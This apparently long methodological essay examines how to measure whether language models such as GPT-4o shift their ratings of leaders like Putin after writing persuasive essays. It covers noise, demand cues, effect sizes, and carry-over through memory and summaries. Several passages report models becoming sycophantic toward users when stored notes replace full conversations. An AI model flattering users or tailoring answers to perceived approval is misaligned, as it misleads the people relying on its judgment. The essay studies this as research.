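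The researchers think the word ratings are more reliable than the number ratings, because language models handle text better than numbers. For the main analysis they averaged the two, which turns 2.5 and 3.5 into 3, a rating GPT-4o gave in neither form. Averaging was a reasonable compromise, but the choice of ratings matters for a smaller comparison in their second study, between anti-Putin essays written by choice and on command. That difference was significant in the word ratings (P = 0.015) but not in the number ratings (P = 0.069).

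A separate check of GPT-4o suggests that the problem goes beyond arithmetic. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), GPT-4o rated its own stance on a five-point scale, and its rating matched the stance that judges saw in its written arguments in 66 percent of 50 cases. The judges, two people and another model, often disagreed with each other too, so some of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of turning an argument into a number.

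### One question or several

The size of the shift depended heavily on the question. A researcher who asked only how visionary Putin is would have found almost no effect from a pro-Putin essay. Asking several questions reduces the risk of relying on an unrepresentative one. The four ratings tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and normally ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.84), but some of that agreement comes from the essays, which pushed all four ratings the same way. The four ratings in a conversation also share one essay, so the sample is 150 conversations rather than 600 independent ratings.

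When several questions are asked in sequence, the earlier ones can also affect answers to the later ones. In a 1948 American survey, about 37 percent of people would let communist reporters into the country when that question came first, but about 73 percent would when it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters. A model's earlier ratings could affect its later ones in the same way, which is why the Putin experiment used separate branches. A sequence is closer to an ordinary conversation, though, and a researcher could run both versions, randomising the order of the questions in the sequence, and compare the results.

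### Demand characteristics

In 1962, the psychiatrist Martin Orne described trying to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave them stacks of sheets of addition problems, and later told them to tear up each sheet after finishing it. They kept going for hours. Orne concluded that people in experiments try hard to be good subjects, which includes working out what the experimenter hopes to find. He called the cues they use to do this *demand characteristics*.

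A request for more pro-Putin essays could be such a cue. Lehr and colleagues worried that GPT-4o would take it as a sign that they liked Putin, and they had noticed that it rated him more highly after a user called him underrated. They added the instruction about the prior task to reduce this risk. A later section discusses how much of the shift is agreement with the user.

The instruction could also remind the model of the essay just before the rating. In the control conversations, it would only remind the model of an unrelated essay on the normal distribution. If a reminder strengthens the essay's influence, the shift should be larger with the instruction than without it.

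The pilots suggest the opposite. In the first pilot, which did not include the instruction, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 2.10 after an anti-Putin essay, 3.97 after a control essay and 5.14 after a pro-Putin essay. In the first main study, which included it, the control rating was almost the same, but the gap between the ratings after pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays was only half as large. Other differences could also explain the smaller gap. The pilot used slightly different essay requests, left the memory feature on and did not invite answers between whole numbers, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two studies.

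Two later pilots allow a closer comparison, with 20 conversations per group. Without the instruction, Cohen's d between pro-Putin and anti-Putin essays was 6.6 when the model had a nominal choice of essay and 5.2 when it had none. With the instruction, d was 4.0 and 2.3, respectively. The researchers ran the pilots one after the other instead of assigning conversations to them at random, and standardized each pilot's ratings separately. A lower d could therefore mean that the essays moved the ratings less, or that the ratings within each group varied more.

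So the instruction probably reduced the shift, and a simple reminder effect is unlikely. The remaining shift still may not reflect GPT-4o's true attitude, because the instruction suggests that the researchers want ratings unaffected by the essay, and a model could respond by adjusting its answer too little or too much. But the remaining shift is hard to explain as obedience to the latest instruction, which told GPT-4o to do the opposite.

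### Separating the essay from the person who asked for it

Psychologists have tried to solve the same problem by changing who asks the question. In *When Dissonance Fails* (1965), Milton Rosenberg paid Ohio State students to argue that their football team should not play in the Rose Bowl. A different experimenter, supposedly working on an unrelated survey, then collected their opinions. Students who had received more money moved further toward the position they had argued, the reverse of what Festinger and Carlsmith had found. Rosenberg thought that when one experimenter handles both parts, well-paid students may suspect that they are being tested on whether money can change their opinions, and resist. In 1967, Linder, Cooper and Jones found that higher pay led to less change when students felt free to refuse to write the essay, and to more change when they did not.

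This is harder to arrange for a model. A researcher can present a new message as coming from someone else, but the original request is still in the context window, and starting a fresh context removes the essay along with the request. A researcher who controls the transcript could delete the request and keep the essay. Alternatively, the user could write that they dislike Putin but don't have enough essays in his favour. If the model's rating still rises after the essay, the rise is unlikely to come from a wish to match the user's opinion.

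As another check, Orne described the procedure to people who had not gone through it and asked how they would respond. A researcher could easily adapt this by showing a model the whole procedure without an essay and asking what rating the experimenter expects. If wordings that make the expected rating more obvious also produce larger shifts, demand characteristics probably cause part of the effect.

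The *bogus pipeline*, which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971, is meant to discourage lying. They attached people to an impressive machine, told them it could detect their real attitudes, and asked them to guess its reading. People usually change their attitudes after writing an essay against their own views, but in 1978 Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi found that this change disappeared under these conditions, which suggested that people had only been pretending to change. In 1984, Stults, Messé and Kerr let participants get used to the machine first, and the change reappeared. They argued that people new to the machine had blamed their discomfort on it, and so had no need to change their attitudes.

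The direct equivalent of the method used on people would be to tell a model that researchers can detect an insincere rating from its activations. There is little reason to expect this to work as it does on people, because nobody knows whether the model would treat the claim as true, and the claim would be another cue about the desired answer. Reading the answer probabilities does not solve the problem either, since they already reflect any tendency to please the user.

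Measuring the advice a model gives may be better than asking for its opinion. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), two judge models score, from −4 to +4, how far a model's advice leans toward the side it picked in a forced choice. The same method could show whether a pro-Putin essay affects the advice a model gives afterwards, without a rating question that would reveal what the researcher is measuring.

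### Wordings that would bracket the effect

No single wording is neutral, so it makes sense to use several that should push the shift in different directions. A researcher could reuse the same pro-Putin, anti-Putin and control essays, starting a separate branch after each essay for every wording below. With 150 essays, eight wordings would need 1,200 replies but no new essays.

| Wording after the essay | What it would help to measure |
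|---|---|
| "Rate Putin's leadership from 1 to 7." | The shift with no handover message |
| The original handover message and question | The shift under the 2025 conditions |
| The same, without the sentence about the prior task | The effect of that sentence |
| "With the essay above in mind, rate Putin's leadership from 1 to 7." | A likely upper limit |
| "If the essay above would influence your rating, correct for that. Rate Putin's leadership from 1 to 7." | A likely lower limit, including overcorrection |
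| "What rating from 1 to 7 would a panel of historians give Putin's leadership?" | Whether estimates of other people's views shift too |
| "In one paragraph, how good a leader is Putin?" | The shift without a scale, as scored by a judge who has not seen the essay |
| "A school is choosing a short reading on Putin. What should it emphasise?" | The shift in advice |

In the control conversations, the wordings that mention an essay would refer to the one on the normal distribution. For the numerical questions, half the branches should reverse the scale, so that a preference for high numbers is not mistaken for approval. If the shift has the same sign and a similar size under all eight wordings, the choice of question matters little. If the shift is two points with the essay "in mind" and zero after a request to correct for it, the 0.8-point shift in the original study depends heavily on the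 handover message, and a researcher should report the range instead of a single figure.

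## Telling a shift from the ordinary variation in a model's answers

A shift is a difference between two sets of ratings, and its meaning depends on what else differed between them. Most studies of attitude change in models make one of four comparisons.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after a task | The question and the model | Random variation, or the first answer if it is still in the context window |
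| An essay against no essay | The question and the model | A longer conversation, or having just done a task for the user |
| An essay against an unrelated essay | Also the length and kind of task | The mention of the topic, or what the user seems to want |
| An essay in favour against one opposed | Also the topic | What the user seems to want |

A difference between ratings taken before and after a task doesn't by itself show a change in attitude. Ratings can also move without a relevant task in between, as they did for the neutral-essay group in the human replication by Vaidis and colleagues. If a model's first rating is still in the context window, the model may repeat it for consistency, or respond as if the second request implied that the first answer was wrong.

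Comparing an essay with no essay avoids asking the model for two ratings in the same conversation. But the conversation with the essay is several hundred words longer, which might itself affect the rating. Lehr and colleagues controlled for length by having their control group write about the normal distribution. That essay matches the essays about Putin in length and purpose, but not in subject. Mentioning Putin could itself change later ratings of him, and using a neutral essay about his career as a control would measure that effect.

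Comparing favourable with unfavourable essays also holds the subject constant, but it doesn't show how much each kind moved the ratings. In the pilot on Xi Jinping, leadership ratings differed by 2.35 points between the two kinds of essay. Measured against the control ratings, the unfavourable kind accounted for 2.05 points of this gap and the favourable kind for only 0.30.

### How noise can look like a change of mind

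Suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time and option B 20%. If someone asks it the same question in two separate conversations, it will answer A and then B in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), and B and then A in another 16%. The two answers therefore differ 32% of the time, although the model hasn't changed. In general, if a model picks A with probability p, its two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a model with no preference, 18% for one that picks A 90% of the time, and 2% for one that picks it 99% of the time. Ratings on a numbered scale differ more often because there are more possible answers. With the invented probabilities used earlier for a politician's rating (0.3, 0.6 and 0.1), two independent ratings differ 54% of the time.

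The proportion of changed answers also measures real shifts poorly. If an essay lowers the probability that a model answers A from 0.8 to 0.6, the proportion rises only from 32% to 44%, even though the shift is considerable. If an essay raises the probability to 0.9, the proportion falls to 26%, so the model's answers change less often than they would have without the essay, even though the model has shifted. The net change in the share of A answers doesn't have this problem, because random changes in opposite directions cancel out.

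Geng and colleagues asked models a question, had them debate or read something, and asked again. For binary questions they report the percentage of answers that changed. For questions on a scale from 0 to 100, they use a direction-aligned score:

d = y_post − y_init

s = +1 if y_init < 50, and s = −1 if y_init > 50

d_rescaled = s · d

Here y_init is the first answer, y_post is the second, and d is a plain difference, not Cohen's d. The reported effect is the average of d_rescaled over all n cases, (1/n) Σ sᵢ(y_post,i − y_init,i). A positive score means that the model moved away from the side it started on. (The formula gives no value for s when the first answer is exactly 50, which the scale labels as neutral.)

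Now take a model that answers 40 or 60 at random, with equal probability, whatever it has read:

| First answer | Second answer | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | +1 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | +1 | +20 |
| 60 | 40 | −1 | +20 |
| 60 | 60 | −1 | 0 |

All four cases are equally likely, so the average "shift" is +10. The plain difference d correctly averages zero. The bias arises because s is calculated as if the first answer were the model's real starting point, when that answer is partly random. A model that answers 60 or 80 at random would score zero on average, because its first answer is always on the same side of 50. The bias therefore affects questions on which the model has no firm position, which are also those where we would expect persuasion to work best.

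Researchers can estimate ordinary variation by asking a model the same questions twice with no task in between, then subtract it from the shift they measure after a task. Geng and colleagues do not report such a baseline. For the reading experiment, they test whether the average proportion of changed answers is greater than zero. It almost has to be, because a proportion can't be negative and any random change makes it positive. They should have compared it with the proportion that changes when the model reads nothing.

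When GPT-5 researched 14 political books and speeches on the web, an average of only 1.7% of its answers to 51 political questions changed, and for five of the texts none did. That figure includes random variation, so GPT-5's answers to these questions must be very stable. After it read *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a set of conservative policy proposals, 16 of the 51 answers (31.4%) changed, which is far too many to be random variation.

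After Grok 4 read progressive texts, between 14% and 28% of its binary answers changed, but its average answer on a 0-to-100 scale moved by at most 1.2 points. Many of the binary changes may have been random, or real changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

The debates and persuasion tasks used different questions, which the researchers chose because two models had disagreed about them. Choosing questions this way can greatly inflate the apparent shift. If one model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time and another 95% of the time, they will disagree in 23% of first attempts. In 19 of every 23 disagreements, the first model will have given the answer it gives less often. If a researcher keeps only the disagreements and asks again with no debate in between, the first model will change its answer 70% of the time and the second 21% of the time. The first model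 would look very easy to persuade, although it is only a little less consistent than the second.

This bias arises only if the answers used to select the questions also serve as the "before" measurement, and asking the questions again after selection would remove it. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the change either, because the proportion of changed actions grew considerably as the persuasion went from two rounds to ten, whereas purely random variation would have been about the same at every length. But we can't use the figures to rank models by how persuadable they are unless we know how often each one changes its answers without persuasion.

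### The same mistake in research on human choice

Psychologists made a similar mistake for about fifty years. In the *free-choice paradigm*, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they liked about equally, and then rate or rank the set again. The second time, they usually place the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Researchers took this "spreading" as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more, as dissonance theory predicts.

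In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that spreading would occur even if preferences never changed. Suppose someone gives two posters the same rating but actually likes one slightly more. They will probably choose that one. They will probably also rate it higher the second time, because the chance variation that made the first two ratings equal is unlikely to recur. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* describes this as regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more typical one.

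To test this, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints after the first ranking, as usual. The other half made the same choice after the second ranking, too late to affect either one. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 ranks in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 100 people who expected to receive the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. Choosing may have had a real effect there (P = 0.06), but about half of the apparent effect appeared in the group that had not yet chosen.

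Chen and Risen also supplied a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. The experiments do not depend on the theorem, and neither do the simulations in Izuma and Murayama's *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013). Izuma and Murayama gave each item a fixed true preference, added random noise to the simulated participants' ratings, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. Spreading appeared although no preference changed. It was larger for choices between closely matched items than for easy choices. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so finding it does not rule out the artefact.

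One of Chen and Risen's examples closely resembles the test against zero. In an earlier study, four-year-olds chose one sticker (A) over another (B), then chose between B and a third sticker (C) that they had seemed to like equally. They picked B 37% of the time. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But if a child has even slight preferences among the stickers, choosing A over B leaves three possible orders, ABC, ACB and CAB, and C is ahead of B in two of them. The children would therefore be expected to pick B about a third of the time even if their preferences hadn't changed.

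Essay experiments mostly avoid this problem, as Chen and Risen note, because everyone who is asked to write the essay does so, and the essay therefore depends on the researcher's request rather than the writer's existing opinion. If many people refused, the remaining writers would be those who disliked the position least, and their ratings would be higher for that reason alone. Lehr and colleagues discarded and reran conversations in which GPT-4o refused, which could have had a similar but small effect. Even if GPT-4o had refused one pro-Putin request in twenty, and would have rated Putin two points lower in those conversations, leaving them out would have raised the average by only 0.1 points. The problem would be much more serious if researchers gave a model a real choice of side and then grouped the conversations by the essay it wrote.

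### Accounts and days

Averaging over many conversations removes random variation, but not a change in the model. Lehr and colleagues had seen GPT-4o rate Putin lower in one account than in another, so they ran their conversations in matched groups. A "personality", as they call it, seemed to last a few days in an account before another replaced it, though they did not test this rigorously.

Such drift could make a shift appear where there was none. If a researcher collected all the anti-Putin essays in an account where GPT-4o happened to evaluate Putin more negatively, and the control essays in another, the difference between the accounts would look like an effect of the essays. Swapping the accounts could hide a real effect.

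The researchers kept strictly to the matching. When an account reached its message limit partway through a group, they waited for the limit to reset instead of switching accounts. The second study had six kinds of conversation, so they collected them in groups of six. When they later found that they had asked for ratings in one conversation even though GPT-4o had refused to write the essay, they reran all six conversations in that group.

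The published averages suggest that this care was worthwhile. The first study ended on 20 October 2024 and the second began two days later. One control group in the second study received exactly the same messages as the control group in the first, but its average rating of Putin's economic policies was 4.35, compared with 4.67 in the first study. This is the largest of the four differences between the two groups, but it is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. In the first study, a pro-Putin essay raised the economic rating by 0.56 points. Measured against the later control group, the apparent effect would have been 0.88 points.

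Matching does not show which versions of the model were involved, or whether the essays affected some versions more than others. A researcher can avoid this problem by running a downloadable model, because its weights and instructions change only when the researcher changes them.

### Why a d of 2 means less than it seems to

Cohen's d for the first Putin study can be recalculated from the published means and standard deviations of the combined score. With 50 conversations in each group, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances:

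- Pro-Putin against control: (1.035 + 0.002) / √((0.447² + 0.509²)/2) = 1.037 / 0.479 = 2.16
- Control against anti-Putin: (−0.002 + 1.033) / √((0.509² + 0.632²)/2) = 1.031 / 0.574 = 1.80
- Pro-Putin against anti-Putin: (1.035 + 1.033) / √((0.447² + 0.632²)/2) = 2.068 / 0.547 = 3.78

These match the paper's figures to within rounding, so the arithmetic is right. But the comparison with the human replication showed that repeated runs of one model vary far less than people do, and the same shift produces a larger d when answers vary less.

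The pilots contain some extreme examples:

| Comparison in points on a 7-point scale | Difference | Pooled standard deviation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin's leadership, pro against control (main study) | 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.83 |
| Putin's effect on Russia, pro against anti, essay on command | 2.40 | 0.41 | 5.88 |
| The same, with a nominal choice of essay | 2.90 | 0.15 | 18.79 |
| Putin's leadership style, pro against anti, nominal choice | 3.26 | 0.31 | 10.41 |
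| Sisi's leadership, pro against control, nominal choice | 1.00 | 0 | Undefined |

Offering a choice of essay increased the gap in ratings of Putin's effect on Russia by about a fifth, but more than tripled d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that the low standard deviations partly explain this. In the Sisi pilot, all 15 ratings after a favourable essay were 5 and all 10 control ratings were 4, so the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

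If GPT-4o's leadership ratings had varied as much as people's opinions did in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, where the pooled standard deviation was about 1.76, the same 0.81-point rise would have given a d of 0.46. That is larger than the replication's 0.26 and slightly smaller than the lower of the earlier pooled estimates. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but it puts the effect within the range seen in humans.

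The standardized means are also hard to interpret. The researchers divided the ratings by their standard deviation across all 150 conversations, which includes the differences the essays caused. With three equal groups spaced evenly around zero, the outer means can't go beyond about ±1.22, however far apart the original ratings are. The reported means of 1.035 and −1.033 are close to that limit, so essays with twice the effect could barely have moved them further from zero.

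A shift with a large d is easy to detect. With a d of about 2, five or six conversations per group would usually be enough to show that the shift isn't zero.

### Why 150 conversations are not 150 participants

We can learn something about people in general from an experiment on 150 people, but the 150 conversations with GPT-4o all used the same few prompts about the same man. GPT-4o wrote a new essay each time, so the conversations sample variation in the essays, but not in the leader, the policy, the way of asking for the essay or the model. More conversations would give a more precise result for these prompts but very little information about anything else.

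Suppose a researcher wants to know the average shift in GPT-4o's leadership ratings after a favourable essay about any controversial leader. With T leaders and N conversations per group, spread evenly over them, the standard error of the estimate is

√(τ²/T + 2σ²/N),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true shift from one leader to another, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings for one leader after one kind of essay. Increasing N reduces only the second term.

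The Putin study and the pilots with a nominal choice give shifts of 0.81 points for Putin, 0.30 for Xi and 1.00 for Sisi. The standard deviation of these shifts is 0.36, which is a very rough estimate of τ because it comes from only three leaders and the procedures differed slightly. With this τ and a σ of 0.44, one leader and 50 conversations per group give a standard error of 0.37. Tripling the number of conversations lowers it by less than 0.01. Spreading the original 50 conversations per group evenly over ten leaders lowers it to 0.14.

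The same reasoning applies to wordings. A researcher could write ten versions of the essay request and ten of the rating question, and draw a new combination for each matched group of conversations. The average shift would then depend less on any one phrase, and its variation across combinations would show how much the phrasing matters. Including topics on which the model's ratings are already firm would also help show whether the effect appears on all topics or only where its ratings are not firm.

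Geng and colleagues used many more topics, but they too sometimes treat each answer as an independent observation. One of their tests compares how often four models changed their answers, with a sample size of 2,184. That is four models times 14 texts times 39 questions, so each question appears 56 times. If answers to some questions shift more easily than others, the test overstates the evidence. Geng and colleagues call for more domains, topics and repeated runs.

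### Ceilings and whole distributions

A rating that is already high can't rise much. After control essays, GPT-4o rated Putin's vision at 5.05. A pro-Putin essay raised that rating by 0.11 points, and an anti-Putin essay lowered it by 0.61. GPT-4o rated his effect on Russia at 3.03 after control essays, which left more room to rise than to fall. The pro-Putin essay raised that rating by 1.54 points, and the anti-Putin essay lowered it by 0.60.

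The highest rating a model will give may also be lower than the top of the scale, which here is 7. In an early pilot on Putin's vision, GPT-4o gave a 6 in 49 of 50 conversations after a pro-Putin essay and a 5 in the other. The control average was 5.85, so if GPT-4o does not go above 6, an essay could have raised the average by at most 0.15. Such a limit can't fully explain the result of the main study, where the ratings were almost a point lower and still barely rose. GPT-4o may have had little to say about Putin's vision that was not already reflected in its control rating.

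Geng and colleagues found larger shifts after conservative texts than after progressive ones, and suggest a similar reason. The models' first answers were mostly progressive, which left more room to move the other way. Comparing the two directions is fairer on topics with a control rating near the middle of the scale. For binary questions, log-odds help because they stretch the ends of the scale. On that measure, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger change (0.75) than from 50% to 60% (0.41).

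An average can also hide how much individual ratings vary. The standard deviation of the economic rating was 0.38 after pro-Putin essays, 0.56 after control essays and 0.75 after anti-Putin essays. The anti-Putin essays therefore made the rating less predictable as well as lowering it by 0.6 points, perhaps because some attacked Putin's economic record and others concentrated on repression or war. If so, the average doesn't represent the ratings after either kind of essay well, and a researcher should plot all the ratings and check them against the essays.

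The *total variation distance* can be used to compare whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each answer, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. In the invented example where an essay changes the probabilities of a 3, 4 and 5 from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. Unlike a difference in means, it would detect the change if an essay turned answers that were all 4s into equal numbers of 1s and 7s.

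But this measure has the same weakness as the proportion of changed answers, since it can't be negative and noise always pushes it up. Even without an essay, two batches of 50 ratings drawn from the first of those distributions would be about 0.10 apart on average. A researcher with access to the answer probabilities can calculate the distance for each essay without sampling any ratings. Otherwise, the best check is to shuffle the labels "pro", "anti" and "control" at random within each matched group of conversations and recalculate the distance. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often chance produces a distance at least as large as the one observed.

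## Asking again in a fresh context

If a model has fixed weights and no memory feature, an essay in one conversation can't affect its answers in a new one. So if we open a new conversation and ask GPT-4o to rate Putin again, we already know that the essay won't make the rating higher than usual. With a person, asking again later would be a sensible way to find out whether a change in attitude had lasted.

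In a fresh context, the model's input contains only the rating question x and any hidden instructions s, so the distribution of ratings is p(y | x, s). This distribution is the same whether the model praised Putin, attacked him or wrote about the normal distribution in another conversation. The expected lasting shift is therefore p(y | x, s) − p(y | x, s) = 0 for every rating y.

This argument isn't specific to GPT-4o. It applies equally to a model that adopts the view of every essay it writes and to one that no essay can influence. A return to the base rate is therefore not evidence that the in-context shift was shallow or that the model was only playing a role.

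A difference between ratings in fresh contexts would be informative only about the experiment. It could be due to chance, a memory feature left on by mistake, or a change in the model or its hidden instructions. Such a change may be why GPT-4o rated Putin's economic policies differently in the two identical control groups of the Putin experiment. A few fresh-context ratings are therefore a useful check on the experimental setup.

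### What can carry an essay into a new conversation

Asking again in a fresh context becomes informative when something from the old conversation carries over to the new one. This can happen through a memory feature or further training on the transcript. It can also happen through the notes that software agents, which use a language model to work through long tasks, often save in files to read later.

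Long sessions can have the same effect without anyone opening a new conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that when the context window is 90 to 95 percent full, an agent's software usually has the model summarise its progress, then starts a fresh context with the summary in place of the older text. This is called *compaction*. The user may not notice that the summary has reduced an essay from an hour ago to one line.

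The contents of the new text depend on the software. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompts from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex introduces the summary with the words "Another language model started to solve this problem", which presents the model's own earlier work as someone else's. ChatGPT's saved memories are mostly about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that, on average, 84 percent of them directly overlapped with the user's words. In one case, a request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana." A request for more pro-Putin essays could become a note that the user likes Putin, with no mention of what the model wrote.

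If n is the note that the software leaves behind after essay e, the average rating in the new conversation is

Σₙ P(n | e) · m(n),

where m(n) is the average rating when the context window contains that note. A lasting shift therefore depends on how often the software saves a relevant note and how much that note moves the rating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT saved "User likes Putin" after 30 percent of pro-Putin essays and that this note raised the rating by 0.5 points. The lasting shift would be 0.15 points. A researcher can separate the two factors by reading the saved notes, and then inserting them into conversations that never involved an essay.

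### A ladder of conditions

A researcher could find which part of a conversation caused a shift by removing more and more of it and asking the rating question again after each removal.

| What the model can still read | What it can no longer read | What a surviving shift would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | Nothing is missing | This is the ordinary in-context shift |
| The request, with the essay deleted | The essay | Knowing what the user asked for is enough |
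| The request and a summary of the essay | The wording and most of the detail | The gist of the arguments is enough |
| A note that "you argued that Putin is a good leader" | The request and the arguments | Having taken a side is enough |
| A saved memory, as the product writes it | Whatever the software leaves out | A brief record, perhaps only of the user, is enough |
| The rating question alone | The whole conversation | Chance or a fault in the experiment |

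A researcher should compare deleting the essay, and separately summarising it, with keeping the full transcript. Every condition needs its own pro-Putin, anti-Putin and control versions. When the essay is deleted, the model's reply still needs some placeholder text, such as "Here is the essay you asked for", which should be identical in all three groups.

*Retention* is a convenient measure of how much of the shift survives. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) uses a version of it in a design with 200 sessions, half of them continuous interviews and half with a new conversation for every question. It divides the average score with resets by the average score with the full history. For the ladder, it is better to subtract the control ratings first:

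R = (m_k(pro) − m_k(control)) / (m_full(pro) − m_full(control)),

where k is a condition and m is the average rating. If a summary leaves 0.2 points of a 0.8-point shift, R is 25 percent. Small remainders are easy to miss. With a standard deviation of 0.44, as in the Putin experiment, a researcher would need about 76 conversations per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.2-point shift, many more than for the full shift.

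The results may also depend heavily on the model. When Wang and Koch planted a note about the model's previous answer, GPT-4o came to favour the planted answer over its original one in 90 percent of trials, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 12 percent.

Another version keeps the whole transcript and puts unrelated text between the essay and the rating question. The essay is still in the context, so a smaller shift would mean that distance or distraction weakens its influence. The closest evidence comes from *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which tested whether a stored preference for short answers makes models leave out information that a user needs for a decision. When the preference was placed among 18 unrelated entries, it kept between 49 percent (Gemini) and 113 percent (DeepSeek) of its effect. The unrelated entries alone also made Gemini leave out more. The control conversations therefore need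 the same unrelated text, because otherwise the effect of that text could be mistaken for a change in the essay's effect.

### Experiments with saved memories and summaries

Most memory experiments store a user's opinion rather than a model's essay, but they still show what can happen when a short record replaces a conversation.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view, then asked models a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They used 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices where people largely agree on the right answer. They asked the questions with no earlier text, with the full conversation, or with the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They mainly measured how often a model that had answered correctly with no earlier text switched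 to the answer the user's view implied.

| What GPT-5.2 could read | Moral answers switched | Science and medical answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier text | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens (words or parts of words) for each moral question, yet they changed GPT-5.2's answers about seven times as often as the full conversation did. The difference was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers changed 1.6 percent of the time with the conversation and 40.2 percent with Mem0. The row for no earlier text gives a base rate and shows that very few answers change by chance.

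Bensal and colleagues attribute the switching mainly to what the notes leave out. In the full conversation, the model can read the assistant's objections as well as the user's opinion. Mem0 mostly kept the opinion, so the model switched about as often when the assistant had supported the user (43.7 percent) as when it had criticised them (42.1 percent). With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, the rates were 24.8 and 15.7 percent. A prose summary that recorded both speakers lowered the rate to 12.8 percent, although it was about as short as the notes. In a separate comparison on the moral questions, presenting the same notes as chat history instead of memories also reduced switching, from 31.2 to 20.0 percent.

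*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 everyday queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full history or a short profile distilled from it, and asked for advice about ten personal conflicts in which, according to users of an online forum, the person asking had behaved badly. With the profile, the share of replies that found no fault rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. With the full history, it rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the share rose by 25 points with the full history and did not clearly change with the profile. For GPT-5.1, it did not clearly change with either.

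The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues also tried conversations unrelated to the student, and these alone raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. This is another reason to give control groups the same filler.

Stored notes can also affect a model's actions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models notes about a user's traits, such as impatience, in 105 scenarios where those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse settings for their software tools in 38 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the notes were neutral.

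A shift does not necessarily shrink steadily as a researcher removes more of the conversation. The full transcript includes the user's request, which explains why the essay took one side. A note that "you argued that Putin is a good leader" leaves out the request, so a model might well treat the note as a record of its opinion and move further than it did with the whole essay in context.

The closest test of whether a model keeps its own earlier position concerns a plan. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) studied a coding agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, that was trying to stop a program from adding stray line breaks to copied text. The agent decided in its private reasoning to intercept the text as the program copied it, but compaction happened before it wrote the code. The researchers restarted the session from that moment many times, changing only how they handled the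 history. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, in 24 of 35 with a near-verbatim record of its messages and actions, and in 13 of 35 after an ordinary summary.

They then had GPT-6.1 Terra continue the same session. It followed the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a near-verbatim record and in none of 20 with a summary. Every summary had described the work as a finished investigation that found no way to intercept the text. The summaries had therefore reversed the earlier position, and summarizing an essay could have the same effect. If a summary of a pro-Putin essay mostly listed the objections addressed in the essay, the rating might even fall.

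Qwen had stated the decision only in its reasoning, which the near-verbatim record leaves out. The agent could look up the reasoning with a search tool. When the researchers blocked this, it still kept to the plan in 40 of 70 runs, apparently because its visible messages and actions contained enough hints. Anyone who deletes an essay should therefore also delete or regenerate the model's later replies, since the essay may have influenced them.

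None of these results gives a rate of decay. Geng and colleagues measured shifts immediately after a debate or reading task, and left open how long they persist and whether later conversation strengthens or reverses them. They also hid up to 200 of the sentences in the text that were most closely related to a political question, but this had no consistent effect on how often the answer changed. Deleting the obviously relevant passages may therefore not be enough to remove a shift.

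### What people keep after they forget

Some people lose the memory of an experience, though they can't delete the experience itself. *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001) tested 12 patients with anterograde amnesia, which makes it very hard to form new memories, and 12 people of similar age without it. Participants ranked 15 art prints, then chose between two pairs of them: their 4th and 10th, or their 6th and 12th. After naming foreign cities as a distraction, they ranked all 15 prints again.

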